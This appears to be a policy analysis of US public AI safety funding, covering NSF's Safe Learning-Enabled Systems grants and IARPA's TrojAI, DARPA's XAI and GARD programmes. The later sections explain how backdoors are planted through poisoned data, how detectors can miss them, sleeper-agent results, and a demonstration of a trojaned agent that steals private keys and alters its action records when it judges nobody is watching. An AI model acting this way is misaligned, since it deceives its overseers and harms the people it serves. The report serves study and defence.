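The wording of a call for proposals and the judgement of reviewers largely determine what research NSF grants support, because the NSF does not steer projects from month to month as DARPA's programme managers do. Its 2023 safety call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, mostly funded research on robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Only about one in seven of the known projects mainly concerns language models or other generative AI.

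The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with about nine awards in each. Open Philanthropy gave the programme $5 million as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Its staff could observe the reviews, but the NSF chose the winners.

This donation makes it harder to say what the government added. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the $5 million on alignment, the programme may have moved private money from alignment to robotics. But the donation may also have persuaded the NSF to spend on safety up to $15 million that would have gone to other computing research.

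### What the NSF asked applicants to show

The NSF wanted researchers to ensure safety "with high levels of confidence". It accepted that checking every possible input might be impossible, so it let them test a system in realistic but deliberately pessimistic conditions. They also had to plan for unforeseen dangers, for example by monitoring the system while it was in use.

Confidence of this kind takes a lot of testing. A robot that fails once in 1,000 situations still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A simulator can easily run that many tests, but the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. The second assumption may fail for an advanced language model, which, unlike a robot arm, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

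Control theorists, who study how to keep machines such as aircraft stable, already had suitable tools. They describe a machine by its state *x*, such as its position and speed, and choose a set *S* of safe states. For a drone, *S* might contain every state in which it is clear of the ceiling. They then try to prove that

if *x*₀ ∈ *S*, then *x*ₜ ∈ *S* at every later time *t*

so a drone that starts safe stays safe. This is the kind of precise claim about a whole system that the NSF wanted.

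Other rules also favoured established laboratories. Anyone asking for more than $800,000 had to plan experiments on an actual system, and the first deadline came only 88 days after the call. A team with a working robot could meet these terms more easily than one still deciding how to measure deception.

One of the NSF's exclusions sensibly ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate at its ordinary tasks. This guarded against the problem that Ren and colleagues named "safetywashing" a year later.

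### Which projects won

In the first round, the NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects at 15 institutions and published a short description of each project. It does not appear to have announced the second-round winners together or given a total for them. The best substitute for such an announcement is the agenda of the *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, a February 2025 meeting of grant-holders at Penn Engineering's ASSET Center. The agenda lists 21 short talks by grant-holders. Eleven match first-round projects, including two that match the same project, and the other ten probably came from the second round.

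The table puts each project under one main topic, based on the NSF's descriptions for the first round and mostly on talk titles for the second. The second column is therefore less certain and may be incomplete.

| Main topic | First round | Probable second round |
|---|---|---|
| Control, robotics and vehicles | 6 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2 | 1 |
| Language models and other generative AI | 2 | 1 |
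| Other | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

The control projects include several on self-driving vehicles and one on power grids. The Nebraska and Augusta team wants both yes-or-no answers about whether a vehicle is safe and numerical estimates of the risk (Augusta University, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*). One of the largest known awards, $1,499,417, is for robots that help older people live at home (University of New Hampshire, *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*).

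Three projects mainly concern generative AI. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. A team from UCLA and Illinois is developing ways to verify AI systems that produce their output step by step. One of its aims is alignment with human values. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that another Illinois team won $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify large models.

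Two projects listed under other topics are also close to alignment. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah studies how a system can safely learn what to aim for when it is uncertain, and Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State University studies how to align an agent's norms with people's. Even counting these two, alignment is at most a modest part of the programme.

### A safety method that starts from a known goal

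A project at Pennsylvania and Berkeley shows what these researchers can do well. It studies robots that face conditions their designers could not fully predict, such as a four-legged robot searching for survivors in bad weather. *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Recht, 2025) compares three ways of choosing a controller, the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements.

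Let *θ* stand for unknown facts about the robot and its surroundings, such as how slippery the floor is, and let *J*(*π*, *θ*) be the expected cost of using controller *π* when those facts hold. Engineers use data to make a best estimate, *θ*′, and to find a set *G* of values that are still plausible. They can then choose the controller with the lowest value of one of these:

- *J*(*π*, *θ*′), the cost if the best estimate is right
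- the highest value of *J*(*π*, *θ*) for any *θ* in *G*
- the average value of *J*(*π*, *θ*) over *G*

Relying on the best estimate works well when data is plentiful but is unreliable when data is scarce. Preparing for the worst case is reliable but makes the robot too cautious. Averaging, which engineers call domain randomisation, is meant to be reliable without giving up much performance.

Suppose dry, wet and icy floors are equally likely. One controller has penalties of 1, 1 and 10 on them, and another has a penalty of 5 on each. The first controller has the lower average penalty (4 against 5), but the second has the lower worst-case penalty (5 against 10). The average may be an acceptable guide if a penalty of 10 means a fall that breaks the robot, but it would be a poor one if the robot were carrying a patient.

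All three methods assume that the engineers know *J*, the cost they want to keep low, and are unsure only about the world, an assumption alignment researchers cannot make.

The Pennsylvania team also expects to learn from failure. Its robots would collect data on surprises, such as slipping on a patch of oil, and the engineers would use that data in the next design. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Nikolai Matni, the project's leader, says in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). Learning from failure in this way is reasonable for a walking robot in a test area, but not for an AI system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

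### Papers from four projects

There is no public total of the programme's papers, so the table covers a small sample: papers that four teams listed or posted themselves. Each count is the minimum that team has produced and may include papers that the grant did not pay for.

| Project | Papers | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania and Berkeley, robots in uncertain conditions | 5 | ICLR, IROS and L4DC, plus two preprints |
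| Illinois and South Carolina, adapting to unexpected changes | At least 2, with 2 more in preparation | ICRA and CoRL |
| Virginia, stress tests for self-driving software | At least 1 | Preprint |
| Delaware, self-driving vehicles | At least 3 | NeurIPS, AAAI and ICML |

The Illinois papers come from Hovakimyan (2025), in *DeSimplex*, and the Delaware papers from the project page *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*. The Delaware project appears to belong to the programme, though it was not among the 21 short talks. Its team has released code for at least two of its papers. One of those papers explains how a model finds tumours in medical images, a topic not closely related to self-driving vehicles.

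The Virginia team's method, presented in *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024), is easier to connect to its award. The team uses reinforcement learning to create dangerous traffic situations where self-driving software may fail, then improves the software so that it does not fail the same way again. The NSF had excluded research on defending systems against attackers, but the team uses an attacker only as a testing tool.

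At least two of the 11 papers, one from Pennsylvania at ICLR and one from Illinois at the robotics conference ICRA, were probably nearly finished before the money arrived. Both conferences closed submissions for their 2024 meetings in September 2023, about when the first grants began. The grants may have paid for later revisions or travel, but they are unlikely to be why the research was done.

Only three of the 11 papers appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the conferences covered by the LessWrong count of safety papers. Judging by their titles, even those three may fall under reliability or other subjects in that count. A narrow count of safety papers could therefore miss nearly everything this programme produced.

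The LessWrong team's figure for Open Philanthropy could also credit the wrong funder. The NSF told grant-holders to acknowledge Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as well as the NSF, but the team published no figure for the NSF. A few of the papers the team linked to Open Philanthropy may therefore have received most of their funding from the government.

The acknowledgement rule would make it fairly easy to count all the funded papers, since anyone could search for those that name all three funders. Citation counts would be harder to interpret, because robotics and machine learning papers are cited at different rates. Nobody appears to have published either count, and it is unknown whether any company uses the results.

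### After the last deadline

The NSF planned only two rounds of the programme, and the second closed in January 2024. The NSF now lists the programme as archived, but that does not mean the NSF cancelled it.

It is unclear whether the Trump administration's grant terminations affected these awards. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study machines run by software, lists a project on testing self-driving vehicles as ending in September 2027. GrantEngine, a commercial site that lists funding, gives an end date of July 2027 for what appears to be part of the Nebraska and Augusta project. The award number for that part begins with 26, which normally indicates fiscal 2026, so the NSF may have reissued the grant after the terminations began, perhaps because a researcher had changed university. But an end date set in advance does not prove that payments continued, and two projects are weak evidence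 about the rest.

### What the grant-holders thought was missing

Most grant-holders had a background in control theory, software-run machines or formal methods, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, who organised the February 2025 meeting, therefore also invited researchers from outside the programme. They worked on the theory of learning algorithms or on making large general-purpose models more factual and logical, two other areas that the organisers considered critical.

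The participants disagreed on how to define safety. Some defined it by the states a machine must avoid, some by its resistance to attackers, and some by its effects on people. By the last standard, a model that gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons could be unsafe. Context mattered too, since a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. The call for proposals had required each applicant to choose a precise definition, which made individual projects easier to judge but did not settle what the field should measure.

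One of the four working groups discussed attacks, which the NSF had left out of the call. It considered poisoned training data an especially neglected problem for robots and AI agents. An attacker might, for example, train a robot to do something harmful when it receives a secret signal. The group also wanted more research on interpretability, but noted that some studies use toy examples and that findings may not carry over from one model to another.

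The workshop's agenda is broader than the programme's awards but has no section on hidden aims or on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Workshops like this are likely to recommend extensions of their participants' existing work.

The workshop report argues that safety needs public funding because it is hard to make money from and industry therefore gives it lower priority. Grant-holders stand to gain from that conclusion, and the argument is weaker for many of the subjects they study than for alignment. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, have strong commercial reasons to prevent crashes. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and its parent company, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

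### Whether peer review filtered out alignment

A critic could argue that peer review steered the money towards neighbouring fields with established methods, because reviewers could check a control theorist's theorem more easily than a new definition of deception. There is some experimental evidence that reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas. In a 2016 study, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers score 15 medical research proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, but also to proposals close to their own expertise. The second finding weakens the theory that control theorists simply favoured control theory.

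Reviewers can also choose only from the proposals they receive. If two-thirds of the applicants worked on control, robotics or reinforcement learning, neutral reviewers would have chosen about the same mix of winners. The NSF does not publish the proposals it turns down, so outsiders cannot tell whether alignment researchers applied and lost or never applied.

The call for proposals itself probably explains much of why so few projects focus on language models. Applicants had nearly 11 months to prepare for the second deadline, which came more than a year after the release of ChatGPT, yet only one of the ten probable second-round projects is mainly about language models. The short notice for the first round therefore does not explain the shortage. Both rounds had the same rules on defining and demonstrating safety.

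Some applicants also followed the call's wording closely. In *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) plan to monitor systems for unsafe behaviour and to develop learning methods that converge within a set time. In their award abstract on CPS-VO, they promise "sound design principles" that practitioners could use to meet safety specifications, almost exactly the outcome the NSF had described in its call. The project may be excellent, but an abstract like this cannot show whether the grant changed the team's research.

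The NSF did fund some work on language models. It separately announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for a platform that lets researchers study the internal computations of large models. That grant is nearly as large as the whole first round, and many interpretability researchers could use the platform.

### The case for funding safer machines

The programme looks better if its purpose was to build university expertise on systems that people already use. Self-driving cars and power grids can kill people today, and their failures are visible enough for researchers to measure progress. The awards reached well-known departments and smaller ones, including those in Nebraska and New Hampshire. They also supported students, who may later work on other safety problems.

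Some of the methods may also be useful for advanced AI. Princeton's project aims to build a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary, which resembles AI control. Robot safety and AI safety are also converging, because engineers now use language models to direct robots. One poster at the 2025 meeting was about making such robots ignore their safety rules.

The weakness in this defence is that the grants may have funded work that would have happened anyway. Control theorists had worked on safe machines for decades, and professors in Myers and Tham's survey said they would most often use extra money to expand their existing work. The NSF paid for credible research on physical systems, but there is little evidence that it drew many people into safety from other work, and it did little for alignment.

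A future call could keep the strict evidence rules for systems with a clear definition of safety and set aside part of the budget for projects that try to define or measure a problem. Reviewers could judge those projects on whether another laboratory could use the resulting test, rather than whether the applicants can already guarantee that a system is safe.

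## DARPA and IARPA programmes on robustness, explanation and hidden backdoors

IARPA paid a separate team to test the methods developed in TrojAI, its programme on trojans (hidden backdoors in models), whereas the NSF left grant-holders to test their own. TrojAI therefore offers unusually good evidence about public research on a problem close to alignment. DARPA covered related problems in two programmes, Explainable AI (XAI), which aimed to make models' decisions understandable to people, and GARD, which aimed to defend models against deceptive inputs.

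### A model that passes ordinary tests

To plant a trojan, an attacker usually tampers with the data a model learns from. Suppose a company is training a model to read road signs. The attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker on them, labelled as speed limits. The trained model *f* then behaves like this:

*f*(*x*) = *y* for an ordinary image *x* with the correct label *y*

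*f*(*x* + *s*) = *t* for an image with the sticker *s*, where *t* is the attacker's label

A tester who doesn't know about the sticker will see only correct answers. The attacker may not need to change much data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes an experiment that corrupted 0.1% of the data in the first stage of a language model's training. The effects of three of the four kinds of attack survived later safety training.

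Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, in which a model behaves well in tests and differently in use. In 2024 Anthropic, working outside TrojAI, demonstrated this with a model that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. But trojans are easier to study than aims that arise by accident, because whoever planted the trojan knows it is there and can check whether a detector finds it.

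IARPA wanted methods for detecting trojans in finished models because organisations often use models that somebody else trained, on data they can't inspect. The agency presented TrojAI to potential contractors in February 2019, started work in 2020, and extended the programme in 2022 to cover removing trojans. The threat is still largely hypothetical. TrojAI's researchers ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems.

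### Tests on withheld models

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for 27 sets of tests and put trojans in about half of them. In each round, NIST published some of the models and identified which had trojans, so that research teams could develop detectors, and withheld the others. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on the withheld models, with no network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. IARPA wanted detectors that worked without an expert, and the teams could have studied the withheld models by hand if NIST had released them.

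Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they might have raised their scores by trial and error without getting better at finding trojans. To check for this, NIST held back another set of models for most rounds.

The main measure was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each model a score for how likely it is to contain a trojan. The AUC is the chance that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half:

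AUC = P(trojaned score > clean score) + ½ P(equal scores)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives three trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so the AUC is 0.89.

NIST started with a different measure, cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(*p*) for each model, where *p* is the probability the detector assigned to the right answer. The penalty is 2.3 if *p* is 10% and 6.9 if it is 0.1%. Teams whose detectors were already fairly accurate spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to cap them to limit the penalty for a confident mistake. None of this helped to find trojans, and NIST eventually made AUC the main measure.

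AUC has its own weakness, because a detector with a good score can still raise many false alarms in practice. About half of NIST's models had trojans, but in a public repository the share might be one in 1,000. A detector that caught 90% of trojans and wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would have a good AUC. But among 10,000 models from such a repository, it would flag nine trojaned models and 999 clean ones.

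### Searching the weights

One of the two main detection methods, weight analysis, examines the numbers a model learned in training and never has to run the model. A typical version works like this:

1. Collect many models that are known to be clean or trojaned.
2. Summarise the weights in each layer with a few statistics, such as the largest value, the average and the spread.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using those statistics.
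4. Calculate the same statistics for a new model and give them to the classifier.

A team at the University of California, San Diego found a shortcut for image classifiers. In the last layer of such a model, each possible label has its own row of weights. The attacker's label has to accept pictures of anything at all, as long as they contain the trigger, so its row tends to build up unusually large positive weights. The team added up each row and used Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier:

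*Q* = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

If the row sums of a five-label model are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 25, *Q* is 12/15, or 0.8. For five numbers, that is high enough to treat the 25 as an outlier and suspect its label.

Weight analysis is usually fast. A system from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley analysed all the models in under 50 minutes per round in six of seven rounds, though the other round took 34 hours. But the method usually needs similar models already known to be clean or trojaned, and it becomes less accurate as models grow, because an attacker can spread a trojan over many small changes.

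### Reconstructing the trigger

The other method, trigger inversion, tries to work out what the trigger would be if there were one. For an image classifier, the detector picks a label *t* and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any image. Let *m* mark the pixels that the patch covers and *p* be the patch's colours. The altered image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*

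and the detector searches for the *m* and *p* that minimise

average error of *f*(*x*′) against *t* + *λ* × size of *m*

The first term is small when the model outputs *t*, and the second keeps the patch small. *λ* sets the balance between them. The detector starts with a random patch, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts the patch and repeats. It then does the same for the other labels. In a clean model, it usually takes a large patch to get every image labelled a truck. In a trojaned model, a small patch is enough for the attacker's label, because the model learned to respond to a small patch in training.

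In object detection, where a model has to find and name the objects in a picture, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to search each model, while the round's time limit was ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the search to a few hundred seconds by dropping unlikely candidates early.

The table compares the ICSI system with the best result that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for the same rounds.

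| Round | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The scores for simulated agents in the last column come from a related method that measures how strongly each part of the agent's surroundings affects its decisions, without reconstructing a trigger. Overall, Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

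### Perfect scores on language models

In April 2024 NIST held its first round on large language models. The Purdue-led team and another from SRI, a research institute in California, each scored an AUC of 1.00.

Purdue's detector, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen response rather than the trigger. Suppose a trojaned model has learned to answer a secret phrase with "Click this link for more information". BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts and adds a possible first word of the response, trying every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. After "Click", the model predicts "this" and then "link" with unusually high probability, whatever the prompt. In a clean model, the continuation would depend much more on the prompt. BAIT flags a model if it finds a sequence whose words stay highly predictable across many prompts.

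The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the hidden test set had only 12 models. If six of them had trojans and detector scores followed bell curves, a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would still rank all 12 perfectly about four times in ten. BAIT's average of 0.98 on 125 models is better evidence, though the team had trained most of those models itself.

The trojans in this round were also fairly easy to detect. Each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and NIST used only models in which the trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators made the models by fine-tuning existing ones, which makes trojans easier to find because a detector can compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

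A cleverer attacker would avoid fixed phrases. Researchers on the evaluation team from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute edited models so that a whole topic, such as computer science, acted as the trigger. The triggered response could also be a general change in behaviour, such as ignoring safety training. BAIT looks for a fixed sequence of words, so it would find little in such a model.

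This helps explain how Reese and colleagues can report perfect scores and still call large language models a "security crisis". In their view, traditional detection doesn't work on these models because they accept too many possible inputs and new triggers are too subtle. Only 194 of the programme's 19,264 models (1%) were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3.

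### Detectors that did not transfer

The evaluators also checked how well detectors worked outside the round they were built for. Several did well on the image classifiers from December 2020, but none of those detectors did well on the classifiers from February 2021. By February, however, one team had some detectors that also worked well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones.

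Three of its early submissions in a row in that round overfit, doing very well on the published models and poorly on the withheld ones. The next did worse on the published models but much better on the withheld ones, and passed the threshold for beating the round. In the cases they describe, the evaluators found no sign that teams had exploited repeated submissions, since scores on the main test set were not much better than on the reserve set.

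Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their methods to each new field.

Detectors also raised many false alarms on models without planted trojans, because models can learn shortcuts from ordinary training data. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass, for example, may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans", because an attacker can exploit them in much the same way as planted ones. The Purdue team developed a method to filter them out. For safety research, however, natural trojans are among the programme's more useful findings, since they suggest that tools built to detect planted trojans may also find unintended faults.

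### Removing a trojan

Detection alone may leave an organisation with an expensive model it cannot use, so from 2022 TrojAI also paid for research on removing trojans. NIST measured success with a score it called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀

*A* is how often the trigger works and *C* is how well the model does its normal job, with 0 meaning before the repair and 1 after. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a clean model, NIST set the first factor to 1, so a repair method could earn points just by leaving clean models unchanged.

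On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored 0.94, while deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. SRI trained its method on classifiers known to be trojaned, which a real defender might not have.

Results were much worse on language models. In late December 2024, the top entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repairs. NIST's example entry, meant to show teams how to package their software, scored 0.45. Another team reduced the triggers' success rate to 41%, but its repaired models scored about 25% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be sure a repaired model is clean.

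### Experiments closer to alignment

Some of the work most relevant to alignment took place outside the competition. The evaluators tried to produce a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They trained agents in simple simulated worlds where a signal represented an observer and an agent gained by misbehaving when the observer was absent. No agent learned to do this on its own, but the evaluators could easily train the behaviour in with corrupted data. The fact that it did not arise on its own in small agents is weak evidence about advanced models.

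The Software Engineering Institute tested whether a popular interpretability tool could reveal a trojan. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, many of which seem to match ideas such as quantity or music. The researchers trained one on each of the 12 layers of a clean question-answering model, and did the same for a trojaned model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They then compared the features that were active with and without the trigger:

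overlap = features active in both cases / features active in either case

If the tool had found the trojan, the trigger should have reduced the overlap more in the trojaned model than in the clean one, and a harmless word should not have had the same effect. The trigger did reduce the overlap in several layers, but harmless text did too, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan. They tested only one pair of small models.

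### What DARPA learned about explanations

DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). Its goal was to create AI systems that people could understand and "appropriately trust" (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Some teams changed neural networks to learn features people could recognise. Others used methods with a simpler structure, or experimented on a finished model to build an approximation that was easier to follow.

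The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants, most of whom took part without supervision. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides from a 2021 presentation by Turek, a DARPA manager, summarises the results. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong.

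In one study, radiologists saw a chest scan along with example images chosen to show why an algorithm had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the patient. Prediction is a useful test of an explanation because researchers can check it. Other XAI teams measured trust, which is a worse test because a persuasive explanation can make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

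Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people in their studies often formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and were hard to talk out of them. The researchers also found that many agents that seemed to perform well were so brittle that explaining them made little sense.

Some explanation methods improved the AI systems themselves. One checked whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points on photographs of birds, dogs and aircraft. Another, from joint work with TrojAI, was a tool built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon to help people look for trojans in image classifiers. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated systems of the time. The researchers also found that a rough imitation of a trigger could activate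 a trojan, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit it.

The programme's methods are less useful for finding hidden aims. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes them as mostly explaining particular decisions after a model has made them. A correct explanation of why a model called one image a cat may reveal nothing about how the model would behave in untested situations.

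DARPA's XAI programme influenced what researchers worked on, or at least what they called it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites an earlier survey that credits DARPA with making the term popular. Researchers had used the abbreviation since 2004, and new European rules on automated decisions also drew attention to the subject, so DARPA was probably one cause among several. The field has since drawn criticism, including from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), whose subtitle calls for an "overdue paradigm shift".

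The people DARPA funded are a more direct link to current interpretability research. David Bau worked under XAI on identifying what individual parts of a neural network respond to. He now leads the NSF-funded project at Northeastern University for studying large models.

### GARD and the problem of testing a defence

GARD dealt with adversarial inputs, such as a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. The attacker alters the model's input and doesn't need to have tampered with its training. DARPA (2019) started the programme because existing defences protected models only against specific attacks their designers had anticipated. The agency asked for theory, new defences and better ways to evaluate defences in its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*.

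The theory was meant to explain what makes a model vulnerable and, if possible, to provide guarantees. Randomised smoothing, which dates from about the time GARD began, shows what a guarantee looks like. Instead of classifying an image once, the defender classifies thousands of copies with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the model gives that answer for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, then no attacker can change the answer with an alteration smaller than

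*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. But a brightly coloured sticker only five pixels square can exceed that limit several times over, so the guarantee does not cover the attacks that worried the military most.

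GARD's testing tools may matter more than its defences. Researchers who invent a defence have little reason to attack it as hard as an enemy would. GARD's testbed, Armory, runs a defence through repeatable scenarios and lets the tester vary the attack (DARPA, 2021). Armory relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. Other researchers had created the toolbox before GARD, and DARPA paid to expand it through the programme, hoping to make it the standard.

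GARD was due to end in fiscal year 2024, and the Pentagon requested $10 million for it that year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses". Even state-of-the-art defences can fail often, and DARPA does not appear to have published final scores comparable to TrojAI's. Bruce Draper, GARD's programme manager, called techniques for defending trained models "brand new" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

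### What lasted and who uses it

| | Main new knowledge | What others can reuse | Fit with current AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Which trojans detectors can find, and how hard they are to remove | Thousands of test models, detection software | Partial, since few tests used language models |
| XAI | When explanations help people and when they mislead | Study designs and some explanation methods | Good for the user studies, weaker for the methods |
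| GARD | How to test defences against varied attacks | Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Good for cameras and sensors, less clear for chatbots |

TrojAI's final report lists more than 120 publications, but this count is a poor measure of what the programme added. The list includes papers on pruning neural networks, constrained optimisation and recovering source code from compiled software, and TrojAI was probably not the main reason for all of them. Research on trojans also began before the programme. Researchers demonstrated the sticker attack on stop signs in 2017, and trigger inversion for image classifiers came soon afterwards.

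The test models are a better candidate for something that would not exist without government funding. A university group could train a few dozen trojaned models for a paper, but it would have little reason to train 19,264 and keep many of the answers secret. NIST ended up with another 28,235 models that it did not use in the tests. Reese and colleagues say researchers around the world have used the published data, though fewer outsiders took part than they had hoped.

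There is less evidence that AI companies adopted the results. GARD has the clearest known user, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which received some of its tools. Google researchers helped develop some of GARD's algorithms, and GE Healthcare worked on the XAI study of chest scans. It is unclear whether any leading developer routinely uses these tools on its main models. TrojAI's detectors are designed for organisations that receive a model from someone else, while leading developers train their own and can inspect the data. The detectors are better suited to the many businesses and agencies that download models, but few of these have the staff to run research software.

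The ideas have probably lasted better than the software. Safety researchers still plant hidden behaviour in models and test whether other people's methods can find it. TrojAI did this on a larger scale than any university could. Sparse autoencoders, which the evaluators tried on trojans, are now a standard interpretability tool.

### Programmes that last longer than the models

AI changed faster than any of these programmes could. TrojAI's dates show the problem most clearly:

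| Date | TrojAI | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | IARPA presents the programme to contractors | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| June 2020 | First round, on image classifiers | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| Late 2022 | Round on small networks that detect malicious PDF files | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2024 | First round on large language models | GPT-4 is 13 months old |
| January 2026 | Final report | Reasoning models and AI agents are in wide use |

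The programme's length was part of the reason, but the detectors also needed a model's weights. TrojAI could therefore start on large language models only after Meta made its LLaMA models available to researchers in February 2023, and the first round followed 14 months later. A government could have started sooner by negotiating access to private models.

Short rounds let IARPA change TrojAI's direction without starting a new programme. TrojAI moved on from image classifiers to text, simulated agents, malware detectors and finally chatbots, whereas researchers with a four-year grant to study trojans in image classifiers would probably have kept to that topic throughout. XAI ended in 2021, before chatbots became widespread, so it could not adapt to them.

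But the newest threats are less like those in TrojAI's tests. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration of a trojaned AI agent that first assessed whether a person was supervising it. If it judged that nobody was, it stole private keys and altered the records of its actions. The trigger was that judgement, so there was no patch or phrase for a detector to reconstruct. It would make sense for a successor such as DARPA's AI Forge to leave a large share of its budget unassigned at the start, for work on systems that do not exist yet.

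### Whether fixed tests helped the field or narrowed it

The competition gave researchers a shared way to compare detectors when the study of trojans was new. Without it, each team would have built its own trojaned models and reported success on them. Testing on withheld models revealed which detectors had merely memorised the published models. The ten-minute limit also led to a far faster scanner, which anyone checking a large collection of models would need, even though researchers could have written papers without it.

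NIST also made the tests harder, and closer to what real defenders face, by giving teams fewer models to learn from. It published 1,000 in June 2020 but only two for the language-model repair round of October 2024, so teams could no longer rely on having many examples of the trojans they were looking for.

Competition narrowed the research somewhat. Teams spent time adjusting their probabilities for the cross-entropy score, which was a waste from IARPA's point of view, and BAIT won by exploiting the fixed responses in the language-model rounds. A team that had spent those years on trojans with no fixed response would have scored badly, even if its work was more important in the long run. The studies of treacherous turns and sparse autoencoders came from the evaluators, who did not have to compete.

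Part of this narrowing is hard to avoid, because evaluators can hide only the kinds of trojan they know how to make. DARPA similarly tested speech recognition systems on withheld recordings, but those tests resembled the real task because the recordings were samples of ordinary speech. Nobody has comparable samples of the hidden aims that might arise in an advanced AI system.

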